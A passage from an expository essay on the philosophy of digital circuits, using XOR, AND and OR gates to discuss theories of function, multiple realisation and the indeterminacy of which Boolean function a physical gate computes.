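Conversely, one type of gate can fill several roles. Besides producing sum bits and acting as a controlled inverter, XOR can detect errors and compare numbers. In a parity check, the sender of a message adds a bit that makes the total number of 1s even, and the receiver combines all the bits with XOR gates. For the message 1011, the extra bit is 1. If the third bit flips on the way, the receiver gets 10011, which contains three 1s, so the XOR of all five bits is 1, which reveals the error. In a comparator, each XOR gate takes one pair of corresponding bits from two numbers, and the numbers are equal if every gate outputs 0.

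In all these uses, the gate outputs 0 when both inputs are 1, but the reason why this is the right answer varies.

| Role of the XOR gate | Inputs | Why two 1s should give 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum bit | Two digits to add | 1 + 1 is 10 in binary, which has 0 in the ones column |
| Parity check | Two bits of a message | Two is an even number |
| Comparator | Two bits to compare | The bits are equal |
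| Controlled inverter | A data bit and a control bit | The control is on, so the gate inverts the data bit |
| Joining carries | G and T | No reason, because G and T are never both 1 |

OR could replace XOR only in the last role, because that is the only one in which the inputs are never both 1, the one case where the two gates give different outputs.

### Function as contribution and function as history

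On Cummins's account, the final gate's function is to join carries because it can do so and this capacity helps explain how the adder adds. The analysis can continue down from gates to transistors. Cummins thought it should ideally continue until general physical laws can explain the remaining capacities directly, as Archimedes' principle explains why a light object rises in water.

Cummins was arguing against Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel, who thought that stating a part's function should explain why the part is there. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* notes that philosophers worried that talk of functions might commit science to purposes in nature. Cummins objected that what a part does can't explain why that part is there rather than something else that does the same thing. An artificial pump can circulate blood, so circulation doesn't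 imply a heart. Likewise, the need to join two carries doesn't explain why an adder contains an OR gate, because an XOR gate would also work.

Cummins also argued that what an organ does doesn't cause organisms to have it. Some single-celled organisms in fresh water use a structure called a contractile vacuole to expel excess water. Marine species have the same structure but no excess water to expel, and the explanation for its presence is almost certainly the same in both. Cummins accepted that natural selection can eliminate unsuccessful genetic plans, but denied that it can alter a plan. That concession allows his opponents to reply that if animals with weak hearts died out, then hearts are common today partly because earlier hearts pumped blood.

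The main rival account bases an item's function on its history. Its "proper function", as Millikan (2021) calls it, depends on where the item came from, not on what it can do now. For a heart, the relevant history is natural selection, and for a gate it is usually a designer's decision to put it there for some purpose.

Millikan argues that accounts of function that leave out history deal badly with items that can't perform their functions. Suppose the AND gate that produces G burns out and always outputs 0. It can no longer detect that A and B are both 1, so by Cummins's definition this is no longer its function, and it is hard to say what the gate is failing to do. On the historical account, the gate still has its function but performs it badly. Cummins acknowledged in a footnote that people sometimes describe a device's function as something it can't do, but he attributed this to the intentions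 of designers and users, which he had set aside. A defender of his view could say that the gate fails to do what the corresponding gate does in working adders. That seems right, but it requires a standard for which adders count as working, which Cummins's definition doesn't supply. Neander (2017) argues in *Functional analysis and the species design* that physiologists' explanations of how bodies operate use a notion of normal function that differs from Cummins's original one.

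### A gate that is never exercised

In many cases, a gate that never has to act causes no difficulty for either Cummins's account of function or the historical one. If a shop's till uses a 32-bit adder and no total ever comes near the limit, the carry out of the highest digit is always 0. The gate that produces this carry could still signal an overflow, and Cummins requires only that it have the capacity to do so. The designer also put it there for that purpose, so it has the same function on the historical account.

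A harder case is an extra AND gate that receives G and T and controls a warning light. In a working adder, its output is always 0. It contributes nothing to addition, so on Cummins's account it has no function relative to that capacity. But if a fault held G at 1, the gate would output 1 whenever T was 1, so it does have a function relative to the circuit's capacity to detect faults. On a historical account, the gate's function depends on why it is there. Detecting faults is its function if the designer wanted a fault alarm, but not if the gate is left over from an earlier design in which it did something else.

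Design software would normally delete this gate. Lee and colleagues' program, for instance, finds signals that can take only one value and replaces them with constants. This replacement preserves every output of a working circuit but removes the alarm, so an engineer who wants to keep the alarm has to exempt it. Removing the gate by hand from a working adder would have no visible effect either.

### An OR gate that could have been an XOR gate

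On Cummins's account, OR and XOR have the same function when used as the final gate of the carry path, provided that the analyst describes the gate's contribution carefully. The explanation of the adder requires only a part that outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1 and 0 when neither is, and both gates do this. Describing the function as "to compute OR" would include the gate's response to two 1s, which plays no part in how the adder works. The OR symbol on a circuit diagram can therefore specify more than the gate's role requires.

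The historical account is less clear here, because the gate's function can depend on whether it was designed or selected. A designer may have thought "there is a carry if either signal is 1" and chosen OR with all four rows of its truth table in mind. The intended function would then include a response that the circuit never uses. If the adder had instead emerged from a process that copied successful circuits with random changes, the gate's response to two 1s could not have helped any of its predecessors succeed, since none of them ever received two 1s. Selection for correct carries would then be no reason to say the gate's function was OR rather than XOR.

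The history of a particular adder can explain why it contains an OR gate, but the gate's role can't. Perhaps the designer copied a textbook diagram, or OR was cheaper. A student who used a spare XOR gate instead, to avoid adding another chip, could explain that choice equally well. Millikan thinks it is pointless to argue over which analysis of function is correct, and treats her notion and Cummins's as useful for different purposes. An engineer explaining how an adder works needs to know what each gate contributes, while one deciding whether a gate is faulty usually needs to know what it was supposed to do.

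## Whether differently wired circuits are a case of multiple realisation

The XOR circuits described earlier share a truth table but have different wirings, so they look like a plain case of multiple realisation. Philosophers who work on the subject would not all accept every pair, because they disagree about which structural differences matter and how closely two functions have to match. They also disagree about what follows when a function has several realisations.

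Their debate is about minds, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that many of the arguments relied on an analogy with computation, since the same software can run on different kinds of hardware. Circuits are also a clearer test case than brains, because a SAT solver can prove that two circuits compute the same function, while nobody can prove that a human and an octopus feel the same pain.

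### The argument and its origin

Applied to XOR, the argument runs as follows:

1. The OR–NAND circuit and the four-NAND circuit both compute XOR.
2. The two circuits have different wirings.
3. If computing XOR were identical to having a certain wiring, every circuit that computes XOR would have that wiring.
4. Therefore, computing XOR is not identical to having any one wiring.

Hilary Putnam's *The Nature of Mental States* (1967) used similar reasoning against the theory that pain is a physical-chemical state of the brain. A defender of that theory has to find a state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or mollusc, and in no creature that can't feel pain. Putnam thought this possible but unlikely. The theory was also meant to cover every psychological state, so it would be false if even one, such as hunger, had different physical correlates in mammals and octopuses.

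Putnam proposed instead that pain is a functional state. Such a state is defined by a table that gives the probabilities of the next state and of the outputs for each internal state and each combination of sensory inputs. Like a truth table, this table does not specify what physical structure implements it.

In *Special Sciences*, Fodor (1974) extended the argument from psychology to economics and the other sciences above physics. One of his examples is Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good. Monetary exchanges can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills or signing a cheque. A physical description covering them all would be "wildly disjunctive", a long list joined by "or", and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if that list were useful for anything else in physics.

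Fodor distinguished between types, which are kinds of thing, and tokens, which are single instances of a kind. Every monetary exchange can be a physical event (a claim about tokens) even if monetary exchange is not a physical kind (a claim about types). In the same way, each occasion on which a circuit computes XOR is an electrical event, but these events need not all be of one electrical kind.

### How solid the premises are

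The claim that identity requires a perfect match is hard to deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* derives it from Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties. If having a mass of 1 kilogram is the same property as having a mass of 2.2 pounds, nothing can have one without the other.

Someone who wants to keep the identity could say that computing XOR is having the OR–NAND wiring, the four-NAND wiring, or any other wiring that works. Putnam dismissed the corresponding move for brains as ad hoc. Fodor objected that lists of alternatives like this don't figure in laws. He accepted as laws that sunlight makes green plants produce carbohydrates and that friction produces heat, but denied that there is a further law about "sunlight on plants or friction". Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*,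 was not persuaded. The law that water boils above 100 °C covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on, and this isn't considered a defect in the law.

A separate difficulty is that the list of wirings never ends, because adding two inverters in a row to any wire gives a new wiring with the same truth table. A finite description would have to be something like "all wirings that output 1 exactly when the inputs differ", which identifies the structures by their function.

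The claim that both circuits have the same function is where brains usually cause trouble. In one experiment, researchers redirected nerve fibres in ferret embryos so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. The animals could see, which looks like vision realised in a new structure. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, Lawrence Shapiro pointed out that they saw worse than ordinary ferrets, so their visual function was not quite the same. Mark Couch made a similar point about octopus and primate eyes, which have different pigments and retinas and focus light differently, and so respond to somewhat different stimuli. (Putnam had cited octopus and mammal eyes as an example of nearly identical structures.)

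Two XOR circuits have the same truth table, so this objection doesn't apply to their settled outputs. They can still differ in delay, power and glitches. A designer who needs the answer within 90 picoseconds needs a narrower function than XOR, and some XOR circuits don't perform it. "Function" must therefore mean truth-table function throughout the argument. If the first premise ignores timing, a critic can't use timing to reject the conclusion.

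The remaining claim is that the circuits differ in structure. Any two physical objects differ in some way, and most recent disputes are about which differences are enough for multiple realisation.

### Shapiro's dilemma

Shapiro's (2000) standard example is the corkscrew. Two corkscrews of different colours are not two realisations of a corkscrew, because colour has nothing to do with removing corks. Shapiro says the same about steel and aluminium corkscrews, because rigidity is what matters and both metals are rigid enough. But he accepts that a waiter's corkscrew and a winged corkscrew remove corks in different ways, because they use different mechanical principles.

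The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a dilemma that follows from this. If two objects that seem to do the same thing differently share the properties that matter to the job, they are not really different realisations. Otherwise, they are different kinds of thing, and science has little reason to group them together. The only laws true of both will be "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice. Colin Klein raised the related worry that what scientists discover about brittle steel rarely carries over to brittle glass.

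For XOR circuits, the first half of the dilemma excludes differences such as wire colour. The second half is persuasive if the circuits share nothing except that they compute XOR. Some knowledge does not carry over, since we cannot learn the delay of a lookup table by measuring the delay of the four-NAND circuit. But knowledge of how a circuit behaves inside a larger one carries over completely. Any XOR circuit can produce a sum bit, check parity or serve as a controlled inverter, whatever its wiring. Designers depend on these generalisations, so it would be odd to call them dull.

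A follower of Shapiro could reply that the generalisations about XOR are theorems, since they follow logically from the truth table and nobody had to study circuits to discover them. That seems correct, and it limits what circuits can show about psychology, whose laws are supposed to be discoveries about the world. But the reply doesn't help anyone who wants to identify XOR with a particular wiring, because the theorems hold whatever the wiring is.

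### The same but different, and differently the same

In 2016 Thomas Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, turned these ideas into a test. Two sorts of thing are multiple realisations of a kind if they meet four conditions:

- One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that unite them in the first.
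- The variation that separates them is distinct from the ordinary variation among members of the shared kind.

Corkscrews with handles of different colours fail the third condition, because colour doesn't matter to pulling corks. Handle length does matter, but corkscrews with handles of slightly different lengths fail the fourth condition, because this is ordinary variation among corkscrews. Philosophers have used multiple realisation as an obstacle to identifying minds with brains. Polger and Shapiro made the test strict because they think nothing should count as multiple realisation unless it could be such an obstacle.

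The two-case circuit and the OR–NAND circuit appear to pass. They are of the same kind when classified by truth table but of different kinds when classified by wiring diagram. Each circuit's wiring gives it the XOR truth table, so the third condition holds. The fourth holds because classifying by truth table leaves no variation among XOR circuits. The result would be less clear if the first classification came from a parts catalogue that also listed speeds. Some differences in wiring would then merely explain why one XOR part is faster than another, much as handle length explains why one corkscrew needs less force.

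### Matching the grain of description

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in 1999 that arguments for multiple realisation often describe psychological states in less detail than brains. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, philosophers describe psychological states so coarsely that a human and an octopus can both be hungry, but brains so finely that any difference between species counts. Bechtel and Mundale argued that psychological states and brain states match one to one when both are described at the same level of detail. As support, they pointed out that neuroscientists learn about human vision by studying the brains of other animals, which they could hardly do if vision worked differently in each species. Ken Aizawa has replied that these studies don't depend on the assumption that Bechtel and Mundale attribute to them, and that multiple realisation doesn't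 prevent comparisons between species.

The argument about XOR is open to the same complaint, because a truth table is coarse and a gate diagram is detailed. One way to match them is to describe the wiring more coarsely. If we ignore inverters, the OR–NAND circuit and the two-case circuit both consist of two AND or OR gates, each fed by A and B, and a third that joins their outputs. But this description also fits (A AND NOT B) OR (A AND B), which just outputs A, and it doesn't fit the four-NAND circuit, which does compute XOR. So computing XOR can't be identical to having that coarse structure either.

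Another option is to compare the cases each circuit detects. The two-case and four-NAND circuits both detect "only A is 1" and "only B is 1". The OR–NAND circuit rules out the other two cases, "neither is 1" and "both are 1". At this grain, the first two circuits are arguably one realisation of XOR and the OR–NAND circuit is another. Bechtel and Mundale are therefore right that the number of realisations depends on the grain, but none of the grains tried here reduces that number to one.

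### Aizawa and Gillett's more generous account

Carl Gillett argued in 2003 that Shapiro had assumed a "flat" view of realisation, on which the realised property and the property that realises it belong to the same object. For example, a corkscrew's rigidity and its ability to pull corks both belong to the corkscrew. On Gillett's "dimensioned" view, properties of the parts realise a property of the whole. The atoms in an aluminium corkscrew make it rigid in a different way from those in a steel one, so on this view they provide different realisations.

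Aizawa (2022), in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited*, restates the theory that he and Gillett built on this view. On their theory, a property has multiple realisations when different sets of properties of parts, at the same scientific level, produce it in the same thing or in different things. For example, hydrogen and oxygen molecules both have no dipole moment, meaning that neither molecule has one end more negative than the other. In each molecule the two atoms pull equally on the shared electrons, but hydrogen atoms pull with a different strength from oxygen atoms, so different properties of the atoms realise the same property of the molecules.

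This account limits what counts as multiple realisation in two ways. First, a property of the parts must contribute to the result, so a trace element that only gives an aluminium corkscrew a yellow tinge does not create a new realisation. Second, the sets being compared must be at the same level, so describing the four-NAND circuit in terms of gates and then in terms of transistors does not give two realisations of XOR.

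Polger and Shapiro think the account still counts far too many cases as multiple realisation, since "a difference of a single molecule" could be enough. Aizawa answers that how much multiple realisation exists is an empirical matter, and that something can be common without being trivial, as sexual reproduction is. This is a fair defence of the definition, but it does less to show that every case matters to the argument about identity. If two XOR chips differ only in the impurities in one transistor, the difference gives no reason to think that the study of logic is independent of the study of wiring. Aizawa and Gillett can agree, because they tie each claim of multiple realisation to a particular level, so a difference among atoms shows nothing about gates.

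Their main biological case raises the question of sameness again. People with normal colour vision can have different versions of the light-sensitive protein in their red cone cells, with peak sensitivities at slightly different wavelengths. They pass the same standard test of reading numerals on coloured plates, but a finer colour-matching test reveals differences between them. Aizawa therefore also points to transducin, a protein that acts after the cone cell has absorbed the light. Different versions of transducin can realise colour vision without changing which colours a person can tell apart.

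### Differences that cancel out

Aizawa's most direct answer to Shapiro's dilemma is realisation by compensatory differences, which he set out in 2013. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this occurs when several properties jointly realise another property, and a change in one of them offsets a change in a second. For example, a wire's electrical resistance is proportional to its length and inversely proportional to its cross-sectional area, so doubling both leaves the resistance unchanged. Length and area are both relevant to resistance, so the example conflicts with the dilemma's assumption that relevant differences in structure would show up as differences in function.

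Replacing an XOR gate with an XNOR gate reverses the output in every row of the truth table, and so does adding an inverter to the XOR gate's output. Making both changes restores the XOR function. In the carry path of the full adder, by contrast, two replacements were each harmless alone but caused an error together.

In *Multiple Realizability and Evidence* and the discussion that follows it, Polger and Shapiro deny that compensatory adjustments are multiple realisation. They say that multiple realisation is supposed to block reduction and justify separate sciences, and that nobody has thought this sort of variation does so. Aizawa replied with the example of the reflex that keeps vision steady when the head moves. A child's head grows, so the reflex has to adjust to keep working, and natural selection would favour mechanisms that keep its performance constant.

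Whether differently wired XOR circuits are a case of multiple realisation depends on which structure computing XOR is supposed to be identical to. An XNOR gate followed by an inverter is a counterexample to the claim that computing XOR is having one exact wiring. Someone who treats wirings as the same structure when they differ only by inversions that cancel can accept this circuit, but would still have to account for the four-NAND circuit, which contains no XOR or XNOR gate to invert.

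### Six pairs of XOR circuits

The table applies these views to pairs of XOR circuits, starting with the most superficial difference. The philosophers developed their criteria for minds, eyes and corkscrews, so some of the verdicts on circuits are open to argument. In the third pair, both circuits follow the same diagram, but one uses relays, in which an electromagnet moves a metal contact, and the other uses transistors, which have no moving parts.

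| Pair | Fodor | Shapiro; Polger and Shapiro | Bechtel and Mundale | Aizawa and Gillett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wires, blue wires | No | No | No | No |
| 5 volts, 3.3 volts | Probably not | No, a difference of degree | No | Yes, at the level of electrical properties |
| Relays, transistors | Yes | Yes for a switch, doubtful for XOR | No, both are switches | Yes, at the level of the switches' parts |
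| Four-NAND, two-case | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, as both detect the same cases | Yes, at the level of gates |
| OR–NAND, two-case | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the level of gates |
| Four-NAND, lookup table | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the selectors work | Yes, at the level of gates and selectors |

No one counts a difference in wire colour as multiple realisation, because colour doesn't affect the output. A difference in voltage does affect how the parts work, which is enough for Aizawa and Gillett to count it. Polger and Shapiro would probably not count it, just as they would not count a difference in the length of a corkscrew's handle.

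Relays and transistors are the usual illustration of multiple realisation in computing. Fodor wrote that equivalent automata "can be made out of practically anything". But by Shapiro's standard, relays and transistors are a weaker example than they seem. The XOR circuit needs parts that a signal can switch on and off, and both do this, just as steel and aluminium are both rigid. A relay's electromagnet works differently from a transistor, so the switch has two realisations, but the arrangement of switches that yields XOR is the same in both circuits.

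The circuits that differ in wiring are better examples of multiple realisation, even when they use identical transistors, because they compute XOR in different ways. The OR–NAND and two-case circuits are the clearest pair, since they even detect different cases. A lookup table stores the answers, so it may differ even more from a circuit of gates, depending on how its selectors work. If the selectors consist of ordinary gates, the last selector is the two-case circuit again, which detects the same cases as the four-NAND circuit. If the selectors instead connect one of several wires to the output, they need not contain signals for those cases.

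### Kim's identities, kind by kind

Jaegwon Kim could accept every "yes" in the table and still defend identities that hold within one kind of system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the idea to David Lewis, who compared "the winning lottery number is 03" with "the winning lottery number is 61". Both statements can be true if they refer to different weeks. Similarly, pain might be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs. Temperature is an example from physics. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but in a solid or a plasma it is something else, and even a vacuum can have a temperature.

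Kim's version has the form "if a thing has structure type S, then it is in mental state M if and only if it is in physical state P". The exhaustive search for NAND circuits provides a real example. A circuit of exactly four NAND gates computes XOR if and only if it has the one wiring that the search found. This result is substantial because the definition of XOR does not guarantee that only one such wiring exists.

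But the identity fails once five gates are allowed, because the direct translation of the two-case circuit also computes XOR. Choosing a narrower type can restore the identity, but the narrowest type contains a single wiring, and then the claim is only that circuits with this wiring compute XOR by having this wiring. Terence Horgan suggested that a mental state might have several realisations even in one person's brain at one moment. A single chip can contain several XOR circuits with different wirings, so even "XOR in this chip" may be too broad for Kim's purpose.

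Kim also drew the more radical conclusion that a mental kind is not a single scientific kind if its physical realisers differ in their causal powers. He held that scientific kinds are defined by their causal powers and that an instance of a mental kind has exactly the powers of its realiser. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, quotes Kim's verdict that such kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds" and rejects it. Applied to circuits, Kim's principle would replace XOR with a separate kind for each wiring. That might suit an engineer who predicts delays, but one who explains how a half adder works would need a new explanation for every possible XOR circuit, even though each explanation would use nothing about the circuit except the same four rows of the truth table. Fodor similarly objected that an economics with a separate kind of money for each physical form would have no generalisations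 left to state.

### What the argument leaves to structural explanation

If the argument succeeds, it rules out a type identity between computing XOR and having a certain wiring. Each particular circuit could still compute XOR because of its own wiring. Fodor himself thought that the main point of reduction was to explain the physical mechanisms by which things conform to the laws of higher-level sciences. An engineer can do this for both the OR–NAND circuit and the four-NAND circuit, and the two explanations don't have to resemble each other.

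Putnam later made the stronger claim that the more general explanation is also the better one. His example was a cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, that passes through a square hole 1 inch wide but not a round hole 1 inch across. He argued that the shapes and sizes explain this, and that an account of the molecules in the peg and the board would be a terrible explanation or none at all, because it would bury the answer in irrelevant detail.

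Sober replied that "there is a difference between explaining too much and not explaining at all". The peg's colour is irrelevant because it doesn't affect whether the peg fits, but the molecules do affect this, even if Putnam wasn't interested in them. Science aims for both breadth and depth, and Sober found no objective rule for choosing between them. XOR explains why two differently wired adders give the same sum. Their wiring also explains why only one of them produces a glitch before reaching that sum.

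The extra detail can also change the probabilities. Sober observes that the probability in a higher-level law is a weighted average of the probabilities for its realisations. Suppose a factory makes XOR chips in two designs. Three quarters of the chips use a design with a 1% chance of failing in the first year, and the rest use one with a 5% chance. The overall chance of failure for XOR chips is then 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 5% = 2%, which is wrong for any chip whose design is known.

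Sober also found an asymmetry that favours the lower level. If we already know a circuit's wiring, the condition of its parts and its inputs, learning that it computes XOR does not change any prediction about what it will do. But if we know only that it computes XOR, learning how it is wired can often improve a prediction of its delay or its risk of failure. This follows from the assumption that structure determines function, which defenders of multiple realisation usually share. Sober calls the result "reductionism of a sort", though not the sort that Putnam and Fodor set out to refute.

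## One device that can be read as an AND gate or as an OR gate

Someone who knows a circuit's wiring, the condition of its parts and its inputs can predict every voltage in it, but these facts may not determine which Boolean function the circuit computes. Truth tables contain 0s and 1s rather than voltages, so people have to decide which voltage stands for 1, and the opposite decision often gives a different truth table. One structure can therefore fit several functions, which is the converse of multiple realisation.

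### One voltage table, two truth tables

*The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate, G, with two inputs and one output. Each input and output carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high only when both inputs are high.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
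| Low | Low | Low | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Low | High | Low | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| High | Low | Low | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| High | High | High | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

This is the truth table for AND if high is 1, and for OR if high is 0. The electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example around 1950.

Fresco and colleagues use the term "grounding function" for the list of a gate's physical inputs and outputs, which here is the three columns of voltages. Consistently replacing those physical quantities with labels such as 0 and 1 produces a labelling. A system is multiply specifiable if its grounding function has at least two labellings that use the same labels but give different outputs for some input. Gate G qualifies because, for the inputs 0 and 1, the AND labelling gives 0 and the OR labelling gives 1.

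The labelling has to be consistent across inputs and outputs because one gate's output is usually another gate's input. If high meant 1 at the inputs and 0 at the output, gate G would compute NAND, but a wire connecting two gates would have two meanings at once. Only two consistent labellings give the two voltage ranges different labels, so gate G can be AND or OR, but relabelling can't make it XOR. People also can't choose its grounding function, because they have to measure which voltages the gate responds to.

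### Duals and self-duals

AND and OR are duals: exchanging 0 and 1 turns one into the other, as the two readings of gate G show. The same exchange turns XOR into XNOR. The row "0, 0 gives 0" becomes "1, 1 gives 1", "0, 1 gives 1" becomes "1, 0 gives 0", and the other two rows change in the same way. An XOR gate is therefore an XNOR gate when its voltages are labelled the other way round.

A function is self-dual if exchanging 0 and 1 in its inputs and output leaves it unchanged. NOT is self-dual because the exchange only swaps the two rows of its table, "0 gives 1" and "1 gives 0". A two-input function is self-dual if the rows 0, 0 and 1, 1 have opposite outputs and the rows 0, 1 and 1, 0 do too. That leaves two free choices, so there are four such functions: A, B, NOT A and NOT B. The other 12 two-input functions form six pairs of duals. Every two-input gate whose output depends on both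 inputs can therefore be read as either of two functions.

With n inputs, the 2ⁿ rows form 2ⁿ⁻¹ such pairs, and a self-dual function has one free choice for each pair. One in 16 three-input functions is self-dual, but only one in 65,536 five-input functions. Fresco and colleagues use this rarity against the objection that the ambiguity affects only small and uninteresting systems. It answers the objection if all functions are equally likely, but designers don't choose functions at random. For example, both outputs of a full adder are self-dual.

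### An adder that stays an adder

If k of a full adder's three inputs are 1, its output is k in binary. Exchanging 0 and 1 at the inputs changes the total to 3 − k. Inverting both digits of the output also changes it from k to 3 − k, so the adder still gives the right answer when 0 and 1 are exchanged at both inputs and outputs. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 0 give 01. After the exchange, the inputs are 0, 1, 1 and the output is 10, which is their correct sum.

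The gates inside don't keep their truth tables.

| Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (A XOR B) XOR Cin | (A XNOR B) XNOR Cin |
| Carry | (A AND B) OR (Cin AND (A XOR B)) | (A OR B) AND (Cin OR (A XNOR B)) |

The two carry formulas agree in every case. When A and B are equal, both formulas give the value A and B share, and when A and B differ, both give Cin. But the formulas explain the carry differently. In one reading, an OR gate joins two possible sources of a carry, while in the other, the same gate is an AND gate that checks two conditions: at least one of A and B is 1, and either Cin is 1 or A and B are equal. The adder's truth-table function is settled even though its gates' truth-table functions are not. Fresco and colleagues prove that a circuit made only of self-dual components must be self-dual, and note that some self-dual circuits, like this one, contain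 components that are not self-dual.

A half adder stops computing A + B when the meanings of high and low voltage are swapped. Its XOR and AND gates become XNOR and OR, which together compute A + B + 1, because a half adder does the same job as a full adder with its carry input held at a low voltage, which now means 1. The same thing happens to a 32-bit adder if its designer connects the lowest carry input permanently to a low voltage.

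A full adder has the same truth table under both labellings, so we can establish by measurement that it adds, but not which voltage stands for 1.

### Grouping voltages and interpreting the groups

In the example of gate G, we assumed that there were two voltage ranges to label. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, describe a device for which the number of ranges to label is also open. It responds to three ranges, and the grid below gives its output for each pair of inputs.

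| | Input 2: 0–3 V | Input 2: 4–6 V | Input 2: 7–10 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1: 0–3 V | 0–3 V | 4–6 V | 7–10 V |
| Input 1: 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 4–6 V | 7–10 V |
| Input 1: 7–10 V | 7–10 V | 7–10 V | 4–6 V |

To describe this device with two digits, someone has to group two of the ranges together. If the lower two count as one state, the output is in the top range when exactly one input is, and not otherwise, which is the pattern of XOR. If the upper two count as one state, the output is in the bottom range only when both inputs are, which is the pattern of OR. Papayannopoulos and colleagues call this functional indeterminacy. Interpretative indeterminacy is the further question of which group stands for 1.

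| Grouping | Higher group is 1 | Higher group is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 V and 7–10 V | XOR | XNOR |
| 0–3 V and 4–10 V | OR | AND |

XOR and OR are not duals, so swapping the labels cannot turn one row of this table into the other. Grouping the top and bottom ranges together does not work, however, because two inputs from that group sometimes give an output in the same group and sometimes one in the middle range.

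Interpretation also matters where quantities vary smoothly. Suppose a device's output voltage is the sum of its input voltages, so that 1 volt and 2 volts give 3 volts. If x volts stands for the number x, the device adds. If x volts stands for 2ˣ, the inputs are 2 and 4, the output is 8, and the device multiplies. A slide rule works on the same principle, since its scales are logarithmic and adding lengths therefore multiplies the numbers marked on them.

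According to Fresco and colleagues, anyone who says the device really just adds is confusing the accumulation of voltages with the addition of numbers.

### The claim that any object computes anything

A much stronger claim is that every object computes every function. In *The physics of implementing logic*, Hemmo and Shenker (2019) trace this claim to a 1988 book in which Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states. Suppose an object passes through eight different physical states between 12:00 and 12:07, one each minute. It has produced 10101010 if the states at even minutes count as 1 and those at odd minutes as 0, but 11110000 if the first four count as 1 and the last four as 0. John Searle similarly wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern of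 molecular movement in the wall had the same form as the program.

David Chalmers replied that such a mapping isn't enough, because a system that implements a computation must also have the right causal organisation, which includes what it would have done in other circumstances. Putnam's grouping covers only the eight states that actually occurred, so it gives no reason to think a different input at 12:03 would have led to the output the automaton requires. Gate G meets this condition, because its output would have been low if either input had been low.

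Chalmers's condition excludes the wall, but gate G meets it under both labellings, so the condition doesn't determine whether the gate computes AND or OR. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Chalmers accepts that some systems perform more than one computation and doesn't find this alarming. The ambiguity of gate G therefore doesn't depend on Putnam's claim, and someone who rejects that claim still has to say what, if anything, settles which of the two the gate computes.

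### A robot arm and the content of its signals

The philosopher Oron Shagrir thinks that what the voltages represent determines whether a gate computes AND or OR. In *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, he imagines a robot arm with a touch sensor on each side of its gripping surface. The sensors feed a gate that is the mirror image of gate G, so its output is low only when both inputs are low. In one set-up, a high voltage represents touch, and the arm moves if either side is touched. In another, a low voltage represents touch, and the arm moves only if both sides are touched. It is natural to explain the arm's movement by OR in the first set-up and by AND in the second, although the gate is physically the same.

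Content accounts for that difference directly. It also suits psychology, where researchers want to explain how an animal deals with things such as contact and danger, not just how its voltages change. Mark Sprevak had argued for a similar conclusion in *Computation, individuation, and the received view on representation* (2010), using a gate that works at 0 and 5 volts.

In *Author’s Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Frances Egan objects that the relevant facts outside the gate are causal. Touch raises the voltage in one set-up and lowers it in the other, and anyone who knows this can explain when the arm moves without mentioning representation. Egan regards content as a gloss on such facts. That seems right about the arm, since an engineer could repair it with only a voltmeter and a wiring diagram. Shagrir's view also needs an account of what makes a voltage represent touch, and philosophers have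 not agreed on one.

### Physical structure alone

In *Individuation without representation*, Dewhurst (2016) accepts that a gate's physical structure doesn't determine whether it is an AND gate or an OR gate, but argues that the voltage table fully specifies what the gate computes. An engineer who found gate G and its mirror image in one machine could tell them apart without knowing which voltage meant 1. On this view, the three-range device's computation is also determined, because a description that uses all three ranges is complete, and grouping them only discards information.

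This fits the fact that relabelling a gate doesn't change how it works. However, it makes computation depend on details that seem irrelevant. As Fresco and colleagues point out, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would compute different functions, and so would two electrical gates that use different voltages. Dewhurst concedes that, taken to its extreme, the argument might imply that no two physical systems are computationally equivalent, in which case no computation could be multiply realised.

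Dimitri Coelho Mollo tried to avoid this result by identifying a device's computation only by the pattern of its responses. Suppose one device treats 0–4 volts as low and 5–10 volts as high, while another puts the boundary between 5 and 6 volts. On his account, the two devices perform the same computation if their tables have the same pattern.

Doherty, in *Computational Individuation*, argues that this repair leads to absurdity. If a digit is nothing more than its place in a pattern, then 0 and 1 are the same digit in any machine where exchanging them leaves the pattern unchanged. The full adder is a simple example, since the exchange leaves its table unchanged. In a machine that contained only copies of gate G, the digits would remain distinct, because a single low input fixes the output and a single high input doesn't. Doherty allows for such exceptions, but replies that one symmetrical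 machine is enough to refute the theory.

Doherty later helped to answer this objection in *Structuralism, indiscernibility, and physical computation* (Doherty and Dewhurst 2022), which compares the digits to i and −i, the two square roots of −1. Exchanging i and −i throughout the arithmetic of complex numbers changes nothing, yet they are two different numbers. The argument that XOR is not a wiring relied on the principle that identical things share all their properties. Doherty and Dewhurst reject the converse, that things which share all their properties must be identical.

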